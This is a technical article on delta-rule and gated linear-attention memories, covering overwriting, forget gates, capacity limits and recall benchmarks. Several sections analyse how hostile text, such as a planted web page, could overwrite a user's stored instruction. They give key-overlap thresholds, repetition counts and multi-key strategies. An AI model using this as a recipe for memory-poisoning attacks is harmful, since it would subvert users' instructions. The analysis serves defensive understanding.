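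Orthogonal keys give the attacker less of an advantage over random keys early in the attack. If the memory holds d associations whose own keys are orthogonal, the average share that survives m chosen writes is 1 − m/d. For d = 128, this share falls to one half after 64 writes, compared with 89 for random keys.

Without a forget gate, m junk writes do not change what the memory returns for a query orthogonal to all m junk keys, whatever the junk values and write strengths. The m keys span at most m directions, so at least d − m directions remain untouched. Fewer than d writes therefore cannot erase everything from a memory that uses all d directions.

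If the old keys all lie within a 32-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space, 32 orthogonal writes within that subspace erase everything stored under them. Random writes confined to the subspace halve what was stored after 22 writes. Writes that stay entirely outside it erase nothing, however many there are.

Keys that share a common component fall between these cases. Suppose any two keys, old or new, have an overlap of 0.3 and are otherwise random. At β = 1 and d = 128, ten later writes remove a third of an old association on average, compared with 8% for fully random keys. The loss then slows because the first few writes have already erased the shared component, and it takes 61 writes to remove half of the association. The early loss matters for ordinary text, whose keys probably share a component.

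In real layers, β is below 1, so one pass of writes over d orthogonal keys leaves a fraction 1 − β of what was stored before. At β = 0.9, two passes, or 256 writes, leave 1%. At β = 0.5, getting below 1% takes seven passes, or 896 writes, compared with 1,177 writes for random keys. An attacker therefore gains much less from choosing orthogonal keys when β is lower.

Repetitive junk text is an ineffective way to overwrite a delta-rule memory. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) measures how much a token changes the memory as β times the length of the residual. If a junk passage keeps producing the same keys and values, the residuals shrink and later repetitions change almost nothing. An effective attack needs many different keys, and an attacker who can only supply text has to find words that produce them in every relevant head.

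The erasing factor of the ordinary delta rule never enlarges the memory, but Gated DeltaNet-2 gives each coordinate of the key its own erase strength, so it reads old content along a different direction from the key. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that this can enlarge the memory even when a later token writes nothing new. Three of their eight training runs from scratch failed numerically.

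One experiment replayed the sequence on which one run had failed, keeping the first 64 token updates and setting every later write to zero. Gated DeltaNet's and Kimi Delta Attention's memories shrank, while Gated DeltaNet-2's kept growing. In the original failure, nearly all of its energy had collected in a single direction, and a memory in that condition can hold very little else. The failures arose during training on long texts, and the experiments do not show whether an attacker could trigger one on purpose in a finished model.

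### What a forget gate changes

Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that reading an additive memory with a forget gate scales each earlier write by the product of all the gates applied since that write. With a constant gate α, that product is αᵐ after m tokens. At α = 0.95, it falls below one half after 14 tokens and below 1% after 90, regardless of the keys those tokens produce. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) writes the gate as 1 − 1/N, where N sets how far back the memory reaches, so a gate of 0.95 corresponds to N = 20.

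A gate removes the guarantee that some directions stay untouched, because it shrinks the whole memory at every token. With α = 0.95, 90 tokens of any content shrink a full 128-dimensional memory more than 127 perfectly chosen writes without a gate, which leave one direction intact. Gating and overwriting also combine, so with random keys the average share that survives m writes is [α(1 − β/d)]ᵐ. For α = 0.95, β = 1 and d = 128, this share falls below one half after 12 writes.

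Shrinking is less harmful than overwriting, however, because it preserves the proportions between old associations. If every later key is orthogonal to the old one, the memory still returns a smaller version of the old value. Some layers then correct the size. *ATMA*, for example, rescales each reading to a standard magnitude before passing it on. In such a layer, the gate does harm only because noise from recent writes is strong compared with the faded value. This explains why, in the gated row of the table, half the signal is gone after 12 writes but the noise does not match the signal until 21.

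The gate decays noise at the same rate as everything else in memory. At α = 0.95 and β = 1, the noise from an endless stream of random inputs levels off at about 7% of one stored value's energy, compared with 100% without a gate. Once the stream stops, the remaining noise energy halves about every seven tokens, even if nothing overwrites it. A gated memory therefore loses its old contents quickly, but soon after the stream ends it can store new ones with little noise.

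An α of 0.95 is only an example, and trained gates vary widely. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* measured them in single-layer models trained to copy long sequences, with eight heads of 128 by 128 numbers each. The Gated DeltaNet heads had half-lives of more than a billion tokens, so their gates erased almost nothing. In the Kimi Delta Attention model, where each coordinate of the key has its own gate, 43.7% of the coordinates lost more than half their content at each token. These half-lives don't include loss from later delta-rule writes.

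Large models have some heads that forget quickly and others that forget slowly. *GateSight* (2026) calculated half-lives for 2,304 Gated DeltaNet heads in a hybrid language model by dividing log ½ by the average logarithm of each head's gate over a document. The heads ranked in nearly the same order from one document to another, and those with long half-lives tended to write less.

A fast head loses old content within a few tokens of ordinary text, so an attacker gains little by flooding it. Any long-lived content that an attacker would target by flooding is probably in the slow heads. There, old associations disappear mainly through overwriting, at the rate (1 − β/d)ᵐ, or faster if the keys are similar. The weak writes in these heads slow overwriting further.

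Because the gate depends on the current token, someone might also be able to lower it by choosing the text. The stable ranking does not rule this out, because every half-life could shrink while the order stayed the same. *GateSight* used ordinary documents, so its results don't show how far hostile ones could lower the gates.

### What a capacity theorem implies about flooding

A capacity theorem guarantees that some recall will fail once a memory is given too many associations. Suppose a matrix memory with d = 128 holds 128 associations exactly, and an attacker adds ten more with new keys and arbitrary values. The memory can then recall at most 128 of the 138 exactly, so at least ten must fail under any write rule.

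The theorem does not determine which ten associations are lost. A layer that stopped writing once its memory was full would keep all the original associations and lose only the junk. The additive rule makes recall of all 138 slightly wrong. The delta rule at full strength, with random keys, recalls only the newest association exactly and leaves the originals with about 92% of their signal on average. All three outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

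Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, give a small example in which the write rule determines what is lost. A two-dimensional memory stores the answer "no" under a first key, then "yes" under a second and a third. Because the first key is the sum of the other two, its reading is always the sum of theirs. If both of those readings indicate "yes", the first must too, so no memory matrix can get all three answers right.

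The additive rule gets the old "no" right but both newer answers wrong. With well-chosen write strengths, the delta rule gets both newer answers right but loses the old one. Even with a forget gate added, it makes at least one error. If the "no" were an instruction from the user and the two later answers came from a web page, the additive memory would keep the instruction and the delta-rule memory would lose it.

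A memory can lose an old association even when its load is below capacity. A single full-strength write under the same key replaces the association, even in an otherwise empty memory. Unrelated random writes also erase old associations well below capacity. The best possible matrix with d = 128 can rank more than a thousand values correctly, but a full-strength delta-rule memory in a random stream keeps only about the last 150. An old association can therefore become unrecoverable at about an eighth of the load at which even the best matrix must fail.

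The theorems also count distinct associations, not tokens, so a long but repetitive document may stay below every threshold. A forget gate, however, can weaken an old association even when few new ones have been stored. The top-1 thresholds hold for random keys and values, but an attacker can choose inputs that aren't random. Only the limit on exact recall applies to deliberately chosen keys.

Whether a stored association survives depends on how much each later write changes the value read with that association's key. In the plain delta rule, this change is the residual multiplied by β and by the overlap between the new key and the old one. The old value survives if the sum of these changes stays small, even in a memory loaded beyond its capacity, but a single large change can destroy it even when the memory is nearly empty.

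## Can a write under a similar key replace one stored value?

Under the delta rule, a write under a similar key can replace a stored value. After a full-strength write, the memory returns more of the new value than of the old one if the two keys overlap by more than about 0.62. Repeating the write under the same key does not lower that threshold, but writing the value under several different keys does. This can happen even when the memory is almost empty, and an attacker does not need to know the old value. These results follow from the algebra, and a simulation by Hu matches them, but neither shows how a trained model behaves on real text.

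### How a write affects other keys

A delta-rule write of the value v′ under the key k′ adds β(v′ − Sk′)k′ᵀ to the memory. Multiplying this by an older key k gives the change in what the memory returns for k:

change at k = βc(v′ − Sk′).

Here c is the overlap between k and k′, and v′ − Sk′ is the residual at the new key. The write therefore changes the reading at k by βc times that residual.

For the junk write in the first section, the residual was (1, 4) − (3, 2) = (−2, 2). The new key's overlaps with k₁ and k₂ were 0.6 and 0.8, so the write changed the readings under those keys by (−1.2, 1.2) and (−1.6, 1.6), respectively.

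A write under an orthogonal key leaves an old association unchanged. A write under any other key changes it unless the residual is zero, meaning the memory already returns the new value for that key. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, point out that neither the additive rule nor the delta rule protects old associations in any other way. If the keys overlap, it does not matter how different the old and new values are.

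By the same formula, a targeted overwrite does little damage to other associations. Suppose a write under exactly the old key replaces one value with another of the same length, at right angles to it. The squared length of the residual is then twice that of a stored value. With random keys and d = 128, the noise added to each unrelated association has an average squared length of 2/128, or about 1.6%, of a stored value's.

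### One write under a similar key

Suppose the memory holds a single value v under k, so S = vkᵀ. It returns cv for the new key, and the residual there is v′ − cv. After one write, the reading under the old key is

(1 − βc²)v + βcv′.

At β = 1 and an overlap of 0.8, the memory keeps 36% of the old value and adds 80% of the new one. At an overlap of 0.5, it keeps 75% and adds 50%.

After a full-strength write, the new value outweighs the old one when c is greater than 1 − c², which happens when c is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. For values of equal length, the same threshold determines which one scores higher against the reading. The difference between their scores is (c − (1 − c²)) times a positive number that shrinks as the values become more similar. Two similar account numbers therefore switch order at the same overlap as two unrelated ones, but with a smaller margin.

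The threshold is lower if the old value is weaker than the new one. An overlap of 0.41 is enough if the old value has faded to half its strength or the new value is twice as long. A forget gate can cause such fading, and so can flooding the memory with other writes. In the previous section's random stream, 89 full-strength writes halved an old association. Flooding a memory first would therefore make a later targeted write easier, although it would also add noise.

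Later unrelated text does not bring the old value back, because writes under random keys shrink everything in the memory by the same factor on average. The old and new values therefore stay in the same proportion to each other.

### Repeating the write

Write strengths below 1 call for repetition. Each repeat under k′ removes a fraction β of the residual that is left there, so after r writes the total removed is p = 1 − (1 − β)ʳ. The reading under the old key is then

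(1 − pc²)v + pcv′.

As the repeats continue, p approaches 1 and the reading approaches (1 − c²)v + cv′, the same result as one full-strength write. At that limit the memory returns v′ for k′, so the residual is zero and another repeat has no effect. Repetition can therefore make up for low write strength but not for low overlap between the keys. At an overlap of 0.5, the old value keeps the larger weight in the reading however often the attacker repeats the sentence.

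The table gives the final reading and the number of repeats needed for the new value to outweigh the old one. The figures apply when the old value starts at full strength and both values have the same length. The two lower write strengths are close to the lowest and highest layer medians that Hu measured in a test-time-training model with 760 million parameters.

| Overlap | Old value left in the end | New value in the end | Writes at β = 0.5 | Writes at β = 0.042 | Writes at β = 0.0014 |
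|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 495 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 2 | 21 | 628 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 2 | 28 | 847 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 3 | 43 | 1,310 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | never | never | never |

When the write strength β is small, the number of repeats needed is roughly proportional to 1/β. A layer with a β of 0.0014 therefore has some protection against a single hostile sentence, but it also stores very little of a single honest one.

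The old value may not have started at full strength either, since the same layer had to store it. Hu gives a formula for this case. After r writes of the old value and then r writes of the new one, all under the same key, the memory returns

(1 − q)(qv + v′), where q = (1 − β)ʳ.

Because q is below 1, the new value always leads. An attacker who can write to the exact key at the same strength therefore never needs more writes than the original had. Even at β = 0.0014, a single later statement can take the lead from a fact that the text stated once.

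But the lead may be very small. Hu measures it as a cosine margin, which is the reading's cosine with the new value minus its cosine with the old one. For orthogonal values of length one, the margin is (1 − q)/√(1 + q²). At β = 0.042, the margin reaches 0.5 after 19 writes of each value and 0.9 after 55. At β = 0.0014, it reaches them after 568 and 1,674 writes of each value.

These figures apply to the plain rule and are not revision times for the trained models, which compute their updates in blocks of 16 tokens. Under the plain rule, updating in blocks would speed up an attack by repetition, because each repeat would be computed without accounting for the corrections made by others in the same block. Sixteen writes at β = 0.042 would remove 67% of the residual if computed together, compared with 50% if computed one after another.

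### Writing under several different keys

An attacker may do better by varying the key than by repeating the same write. After a full-strength write under one key, no residual remains for that key, so repeating the write changes nothing. A different key near the old one still has a residual, because the memory does not yet return the full new value for it.

Suppose the attacker writes v′ once under each of n keys. Every one of them overlaps the old key by c, and apart from the component along the old key they point in mutually orthogonal directions. Any two of them then overlap by c². Applying the identity n times gives the reading under the old key:

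(1 − βc²)ⁿv + [(1 − (1 − βc²)ⁿ)/c]v′.

The old value's share now falls towards zero, instead of stopping at 1 − c² as it did with repeats of one key. The new value's share rises towards 1/c, which is more than full strength. At β = 1 and c = 0.5, writing under two different keys leaves 56% of the old value and adds 88% of the new one. Endless repeats under one of those keys would leave 75% and add 50%.

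At full strength, the new value outweighs the old one in the reading after two such keys with an overlap of 0.4, three with 0.3, five with 0.2 or ten with 0.1. An overlap of 0.1 is hardly more than is typical for two random keys at d = 128, but ten random keys would not have the same effect. Random keys overlap the old key negatively as often as positively, so their contributions to the reading mostly cancel. The attacker's ten keys must all overlap the old key positively and carry the same value.

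Varying the key helps less when the write strength β is low and the overlap is already high. At β = 0.042 and an overlap of 0.8, replacing the stored value takes 22 writes with different keys and 28 with one repeated key. At an overlap of 0.5, it takes 39 writes with different keys, and repeating one key never replaces the value.

The attacker's keys must also differ enough from one another. If every pair overlaps by g, the new value eventually outweighs the old one only if g is less than c + c², which is 0.75 at c = 0.5. Paraphrases built on one template might fail this test, because their keys could resemble one another much more than they resemble the old key.

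Two weak matches combine in the previous section's example from Oh and colleagues, where two later "yes" answers displaced an earlier "no". Each later key overlaps the first by 0.5, well below the threshold, and the two later keys overlap each other by −0.5. The vectors for "yes" and "no" are orthogonal, and "no" has the advantage of twice the energy.

At full write strength, the reading under the first key changes as follows.

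| After storing | Reading under the first key | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" under the first key | 1 no | 2 | 0 |
| "Yes" under the second key | 0.75 no + 0.5 yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" under the third key | 0.375 no + 1.25 yes | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The old answer is still well ahead after the first write of "yes", but the second write puts "yes" ahead, even though neither write used a key that closely matched the old one.

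The last write also damages the association stored just before it. The second key now returns 0.375 of "no" and 0.25 of "yes", so its answer is "no" again. Oh and colleagues avoid this in their proof by storing the original "no" at a strength of only 0.25. Both newer answers are then correct, though the second key's only narrowly. An attacker cannot change the strength of the original write, and so might have to choose between reliably overwriting the old key's value and getting consistent answers under the new keys.

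### Cancelling a value and drowning it out

The delta rule removes the old value automatically, so an attacker can replace it without knowing what it was. Someone who plants text on a web page to overwrite what the user told the model earlier only has to guess the key under which the model stored it.

The additive rule removes nothing. In the first section's example, the memory held (1, 2) under k₁, and adding (5, 4) there gave (6, 6). For the memory to return (5, 4), the write would have to add (4, 2), the difference between the new value and the old one, which can't be computed without knowing the old value.

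Even so, an attacker can make a new value outweigh the old one in an additive memory without cancelling the old one. After r full-strength writes of v′ under a key with overlap c, an additive memory returns v + rcv′ for the old key, so any positive overlap is enough if the write is repeated enough times. At c = 0.5, three writes give the new value a weight of 1.5, against 1 for the old one. A delta-rule memory would still return more of the old value than the new one after a thousand writes under that key. The delta rule is therefore easier to attack when the attacker can match the old key closely, and harder to attack by repeating writes under one poorly matched key.

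Drowning out one value also affects the rest of the additive memory. Reading any other stored key now returns its own value plus the new value scaled by r times that key's overlap with k′. With random keys, d = 128 and ten repeats, this addition is typically almost 0.9 of the new value, so the attack disrupts the whole memory instead of replacing a single value.

An additive memory with a forget gate can also replace a value, by shrinking the old one before adding the new one. In Oh and colleagues' example, if the gate reduces the stored "no" to a quarter before the first "yes" arrives, the memory returns "yes" under all three keys.

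Knowing the old value would help an attacker under the delta rule too. The attacker could then replace it completely with a single full-strength write at any nonzero overlap. The attacker would write v′/c − (1/c − c)v, which subtracts a scaled copy of the old value. At c = 0.5 this is 2v′ − 1.5v, about two and a half times as long as an ordinary value if v and v′ are orthogonal. The threshold of 0.62 applies to an attacker who writes only the new value at its normal length.

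### When the question matches neither key exactly

The threshold also assumes that the later query is identical to the old key. In practice, a user may ask about a fact in words that differ from both the original statement and the attacker's.

Hu simulated a case of this kind with keys of 128 numbers. Each trial started with an empty memory and a random key. Hu stored an old value and then a new one, each under its own noisy copy of the key, rescaled to length one, and then queried the memory with the noise-free key. Hu ran 1,000 trials at each noise level and used the same random draws for the additive rule and the delta rule. The overlaps in the table are approximate and follow from the noise levels. The margins are Hu's results for the delta rule at β = 1.

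| Key noise | Overlap of each written key with the query | Overlap between the written keys | Average margin for the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.738 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.384 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.128 |

Under the additive rule, the average margin stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level. Retrieval from an additive memory is not biased toward the newer of two equally strong values, whereas retrieval under the delta rule is, even when the two written keys overlap by only 0.16.

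This does not contradict the threshold of 0.62, because the noise in Hu's simulation weakens the old value's match with the query as much as the new one's. If the query overlaps the old key by a and the new key by b, a full-strength write leaves the reading

(a − bc)v + bv′.

The new value leads when b(1 + c) is greater than a. When the query is the old key, a is 1 and b equals c, so the threshold is 0.62. When the query matches both keys equally well, any positive overlap between the keys is enough. An attacker might therefore do better to imitate the question the user will ask than the sentence that stored the fact. A user is most likely to retrieve the old value by repeating the original wording.

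The margins in the table also depend on full write strength (β = 1). At a noise level of 0.05, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.738 after one write of each value at β = 1, but about 0.02 at β = 0.042.

### Why spare capacity gives no protection

One full-strength write under the same key replaces a value even in an otherwise empty memory, because the identity contains no term for the number of stored associations.

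When the old and new keys are identical, no matrix of any size can return both values, and the delta rule keeps the newer one. When the keys are similar but not identical, some matrix can return both values exactly, because two different keys of length one with a positive overlap are linearly independent. The delta rule does not reach such a matrix because it changes the memory only along the current key and does not update it again along the old one.

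It can find that matrix if both associations keep recurring in the text. Each further full-strength write corrects one reading and disturbs the other by c times the size of the correction, which multiplies the remaining error by c. With an overlap of 0.9, bringing the error below a tenth takes 22 alternating writes. Hartl and colleagues state more generally that their own update rule converges when it cycles through a set of compatible associations. Ordinary text may mention a fact only once or twice, and then the result depends mostly on the latest write.

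Spare capacity may even help the attacker. Suppose the memory holds 128 values of length one under orthogonal keys. A similar key also retrieves parts of the unrelated values, and the write subtracts those parts along with the old value. This adds noise with an energy of c²(1 − c²) to the reading under the old key. At an overlap of c = 0.8, the noise has a little over a third of the new value's energy. A memory that holds only the one association has no such noise.

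### Corrections and attacks

The delta rule is designed to replace outdated values. Schlag and colleagues tested this in small trained models. Each sequence contained 40 associations, with keys and values drawn from sets of 20, so many of the keys received a new value during the sequence. The model had to return the latest value for one of the keys. The delta rule did better than every alternative they tried, while the additive rule failed. The memory had room for all 20 keys, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the additive rule's failure.

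Replacing the additive rule with the delta rule also improved language modelling. In a model with 90 million parameters, it reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 33.0 to 31.5 on unseen Wikipedia articles. The test does not show how much of the gain came from revising old associations.

The rule's update depends only on the key, the value, the write strength and the current memory. It therefore handles a true correction and an attacker's false one the same way, as with the supplier's account number in the first section.

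A trained model could still treat the two cases differently by varying the write strength, β. Schlag and colleagues note that above the first layer, β can depend on the whole preceding context. Training could in principle teach a model to write weakly when it reads a quoted web page and strongly when it reads the user's own words. Such a model would also update slowly when a web page contained a true correction.

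The write strength β does not depend on how well established the old value is. According to *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention all predict β from the current token, not from confidence in the stored association. At β = 1, one write under a fact's exact key therefore replaces it completely, whether the text has stated the fact once or twenty times.

*Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) argues for setting the write strength β by a formula instead of learning it. The formula comes from the Kaczmarz method, a classical way of solving linear equations one at a time. In the method's standard form, each step satisfies the current equation exactly, which means β = 1 for a key of length one. A layer that followed this form would make each correction in full with a single write, but it could no longer write text from an untrusted source more weakly.

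Under the delta rule, a user can undo an overwrite by stating the original fact again. At full strength, one write under the old key restores the old value exactly, whatever the attacker wrote in between. But the user has to notice the change first, and the attacker's text can come last. If an assistant reads a web page after receiving its instructions, and the two conflict under the same key, the later write moves the stored value towards the page's.

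## How much do trained models recall as the load grows?

Trained models often recall far fewer associations than their memories could hold. In *Sparse Delta Memory*, Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet layers a list of 200 key-value pairs. The model answered 2% to 8% of questions about the pairs correctly, depending on the type of key. After brief training on similar lists, the same model, with its memory size unchanged, answered 93% correctly on lists of about 175 pairs.

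A model can fail such a test for at least three reasons: its memory may be full, it may give different items such similar keys that they overwrite one another, or it may not have been trained on so many pairs or such long text. A low score alone doesn't reveal the cause, but the cause matters to an attacker. Filling the memory takes many varied writes, whereas a few entries with similar keys, or enough padding to exceed the training length, might do the same damage with less effort.

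### How the test works

In a recall test, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and then answers a question about one or more of them. Each trial uses new pairs, so the model can't answer from what it learned in training. The question usually comes last, so the model has to store every pair, not just the ones it will need.

Tests use different scoring rules. Some let the model choose among the values on the list, which is close to top-1 recall. Others require an *exact match*, meaning the model must write out the whole answer, often a number with several digits, and a single wrong digit counts as a failure. A model can pass an exact-match test without exact recall, because later layers can turn a noisy reading into a correct answer.

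Tests of language models put each pair in a sentence. RULER, a widely used set of long-context tests, has a task made up entirely of lines that assign a seven-digit number to a two-word name. Each line takes about 23 tokens, and a memory layer writes at every token, so 200 lines produce roughly 4,700 writes. If every write used the delta rule at full strength with a random key of 64 numbers, an association would lose half its strength within two lines. To pass, a model must learn to write strongly at a few tokens and, at the rest, to write weakly or in directions that don't disturb stored pairs.

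### Where the models of 2021 failed

Schlag and colleagues ran an early version of this test on small models with keys of 64 numbers. They raised the load from 20 to 600 pairs in steps of 20 and trained a new model at each load. No key appeared twice in a sequence. All the linear-attention models used the additive rule and differed only in the function that transforms keys before storage. The error was the squared distance between the output and the stored value, so the experiment measured exact recall.

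| Memory | Length of transformed key | Where errors appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 64 | from about 60 pairs |
| Expanded keys, smallest version | 128 | near 128 pairs |
| Expanded keys, middle version | 256 | near 256 pairs |
| Expanded keys, largest version | 384 | near 384 pairs |
| Random features | varied | at every load |
| Softmax attention | stores every pair | above 500 pairs |

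The first four rows closely match the limit of d associations for exact recall. The expanded keys come from a fixed function that Schlag and colleagues designed to make different keys more nearly orthogonal. Random features did worse. Even with 512 of them, the model still had some error at 20 pairs, probably because random features leave a little overlap between keys. A longer key raises capacity only if the model can use the extra dimensions to keep keys apart.

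Each model was trained at the same load it was tested on, so the errors of plain linear attention cannot come from facing an unfamiliar load. The softmax model's difficulty above 500 pairs must come from training, because it keeps every pair and has no fixed-size memory to fill.

Schlag and colleagues also varied the load in their test with keys whose values change. The delta rule did better than the alternatives at every load from 20 to 200 keys.

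They trained language models with 90 million parameters, carrying the memory over from one segment to the next instead of clearing it. Compared with reading limited segments, this raised perplexity on unseen articles from 33.0 to above 260 with the additive rule and lowered it from 31.1 to 29.4 with the delta rule. The additive model broke down even though it had trained on uninterrupted text, which fits an additive memory whose noise grows without limit.

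Ordinary language modelling is a poor measure of capacity. When Schlag and colleagues doubled the length of the expanded keys in a smaller language model, its predictions did not improve. They suggest that predicting the next word may rarely require exact retrieval.

### Thirty-two pairs in one small matrix

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a two-layer DeltaNet variant with 14 million parameters to recall 32 pairs. Each layer holds one matrix of 64 by 64 numbers, and the two matrices together take up 32 KiB. Each pair is a seven-token phrase linking two words, so the list has 224 tokens. Larson counted the highest-scoring of the 32 listed values as the model's answer, so chance is 3.1%. Three separately trained copies averaged 99.95% accuracy on 4,096 questions.

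Larson then set one matrix at a time to zero just before the question. Accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 3.4% without the first layer's matrix, but stayed above 99% without the second layer's. Recall therefore depended mainly on the first layer's matrix, which could hold up to 64 arbitrary values exactly. A trained DeltaNet can use half of that capacity, but this experiment did not test the limit.

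Larson also helped keep the model's keys distinct by mixing each learned key with a fixed random vector for that word, giving the random part more weight. These vectors take up another 24.5 MiB. They aren't counted in the 32 KiB because they don't change during reading, but a model without them would have to learn distinct keys by itself.

Larson also added repeated filler between the list and the question, up to a total of 1,798 tokens, and accuracy stayed above 99.8%. The delta rule predicts this, since repetitive text soon stops changing the memory. Larson describes the result as retention through filler, not resistance to new associations. The test provides little evidence about how well the memory would survive a large amount of varied text.

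With 48 pairs, the model scored 1.9%, slightly below chance. That run had only a quarter of the training steps, so the result does not show where the memory's capacity limit lies. Training can fail completely on this task even when memory is plentiful. An ordinary transformer that kept every token also stayed near chance on 32 pairs, even when Larson tried eleven configurations with up to 44.6 million parameters and three times as many steps. Larson did not find the cause. Because this baseline failed, the experiment cannot show any advantage over attention.

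### A larger memory with sparse addresses

Cabannes and colleagues designed Sparse Delta Memory to enlarge the memory of a Gated DeltaNet layer without adding much computation. The new layer keeps a long table of slots, each holding a vector the same length as a value vector. For each token, the layer reads and writes only a few slots.

In the main 8-billion-parameter version, each head has 230,400 slots, which can be pictured as a 480-by-480 grid. To choose where to write, the layer uses the current token to compute 960 scores, one for each row and column. A slot's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so these 960 scores are enough to address every slot. The layer selects the 64 slots with the highest scores. It only needs to search where the 64 highest-scoring rows cross the 64 highest-scoring columns, since no other slot can reach the top 64.

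A softmax turns the 64 selected scores into weights, which form a key that is zero at every other slot. The layer uses this key to apply the gated delta rule to the selected slots only. It separately uses the same method to choose 64 slots to read. If a layer had only 64 slots and selected all of them, its update would be the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

Two keys that share no slot are orthogonal, so writing with one doesn't disturb what is stored under the other. The forget gate also erases less, because it leaves unselected slots unchanged. In a version with 1.4 billion parameters, the gate averaged about 0.95 during training. At that value, an ordinary gated memory loses half its contents in 14 tokens.

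Tokens share many of their write slots even in the larger memory. For pairs of tokens in ordinary text, Cabannes and colleagues divided the number of slots that both tokens used by the number that either used. The average was 0.24, which corresponds to about 25 shared slots out of each token's 64. If each token's 64 slots were chosen at random from the 230,400 available, only about one pair in 56 would share a slot.

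Heads differed widely. One head averaged about 3% and spread its writes over about 30,000 slots while reading 8,000 tokens. Another averaged 43% and kept rewriting only about 1,200 slots.

Some of this sharing is useful. When a text changed the value of the same item several times, successive writes landed on the same slots 130 to 350 times more often than chance, and the model returned the latest value in 47 of 48 trials. Sparse addressing protects an old value from unrelated text but still lets the delta rule replace it when the item's value changes.

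### Two hundred pairs in an 8-billion-parameter model

Cabannes and colleagues compared three 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on more than a trillion tokens. In each model, three of every four layers used attention limited to the last 128 tokens. The fourth layer used Gated DeltaNet in one model, Sparse Delta Memory in another and full attention in the third. Most of each model's information about older text had to come from those fourth layers.

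The Gated DeltaNet layers had 30 heads, each with a matrix of 64 by 128 numbers, for a total of 2.2 million numbers across all layers. Sparse Delta Memory had about 8 billion, or about 3,600 times as many. At two bytes per number, it takes about 16 GB for each text the model is reading, however long the text is, whereas full attention stores more with every token.

All three models then read 200 pairs. Only the type of key varied, and the table gives the percentage of exact matches.

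| Type of key | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct letters | 2 | 30 | 95 |
| Distinct words | 8 | 19 | 90 |
| Numbers | 6 | 7 | 99 |
| UUIDs | 3 | 3 | 99 |

UUIDs are long, random strings of digits and letters. A tokenizer splits each one into many tokens, so a layer has to combine several of them into one distinctive key. Full attention handled UUIDs almost perfectly, which shows that a model of this size can do the task.

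Cabannes and colleagues attribute part of Sparse Delta Memory's failure to similar keys landing on the same slots, because it did ten times better with letters than with UUIDs at the same load. They attribute the rest to compressing the list, because accuracy rises with the size of the memory for a given type of key. They consider Gated DeltaNet's memory too small for the task however well it separates the keys.

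The first conclusion is well supported for Sparse Delta Memory, but not for Gated DeltaNet, which did worst on the letters. The table does not fully support the second. With UUIDs, 3,600 times as much memory made no difference, so extra slots help only if the model has learned to spread its keys over them. Two hundred random seven-digit numbers also contain only about 4,650 bits, and the Gated DeltaNet model has 2.2 million numbers in which to store them. A full memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for a score of 2%, though this does not prove that the layers could learn to store the list.

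The RULER tests show a different kind of loss, because the model has to remember only one fact. On texts of 4,000 to 131,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found the fact every time when the surrounding text repeated the same few sentences, but only 45.1% of the time when it consisted of essays. Among the essays, Sparse Delta Memory scored 71.5% and full attention 89.4%. All three had received extra training on texts of 128,000 tokens.

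The model had to recall only one fact, so the number of requested associations cannot explain the drop. Overwriting and forgetting probably account for much of it, because varied prose produces many different keys. The fact may also have stood out less among essays, so that the model stored it more weakly. This score comes closest of any in the comparison to measuring how a large amount of unrelated text affects a single stored fact, although the essays were not chosen to interfere with it.

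### What training on long lists changes

Cabannes and colleagues then trained all three models for another 400 steps, on about 13 million tokens. More than half of the material was RULER's list of two-word names and seven-digit numbers, in the test's exact format. Each training text was at most 8,000 tokens long, enough for about 350 name-number pairs.

At 4,000 tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model improved from 4.6% to 92.8%, and Sparse Delta Memory from 18.4% to 98.8%. The table gives the scores after training, with the estimated number of pairs each model could recall in brackets. This estimate is the score multiplied by the approximate number of pairs in the text.

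| Tokens | Pairs | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 175 | 92.8% (160) | 98.8% (170) | 100% (175) |
| 8,000 | 350 | 47.8% (170) | 92.0% (320) | 99.0% (350) |
| 16,000 | 700 | 8.0% (60) | 66.8% (470) | 96.6% (680) |
| 32,000 | 1,400 | 1.6% (20) | 29.6% (410) | 87.4% (1,220) |
| 64,000 | 2,800 | 0.4% (10) | 10.6% (300) | 59.2% (1,660) |
| 128,000 | 5,600 | 0% (0) | 2.0% (110) | 26.6% (1,490) |

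The improvement at 4,000 tokens strongly suggests that the Gated DeltaNet model did so badly with 200 pairs because of its training, not because its memory was too small. With 400 steps of training, its score rose by 88 points and it recalled most of a list almost as long, though its memory was no larger. The comparison is approximate because the two lists differed in format.

Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the load doubled but the estimated number of pairs Gated DeltaNet recalled hardly changed, as would happen if a full memory kept a fixed number of pairs and lost the rest. Sparse Delta Memory, after the same training, recalled nearly twice as many at 8,000 tokens. These results suggest that about 170 pairs was close to the Gated DeltaNet model's limit, at least after so little training. Two lengths are too few to establish a limit, and longer training might raise it.

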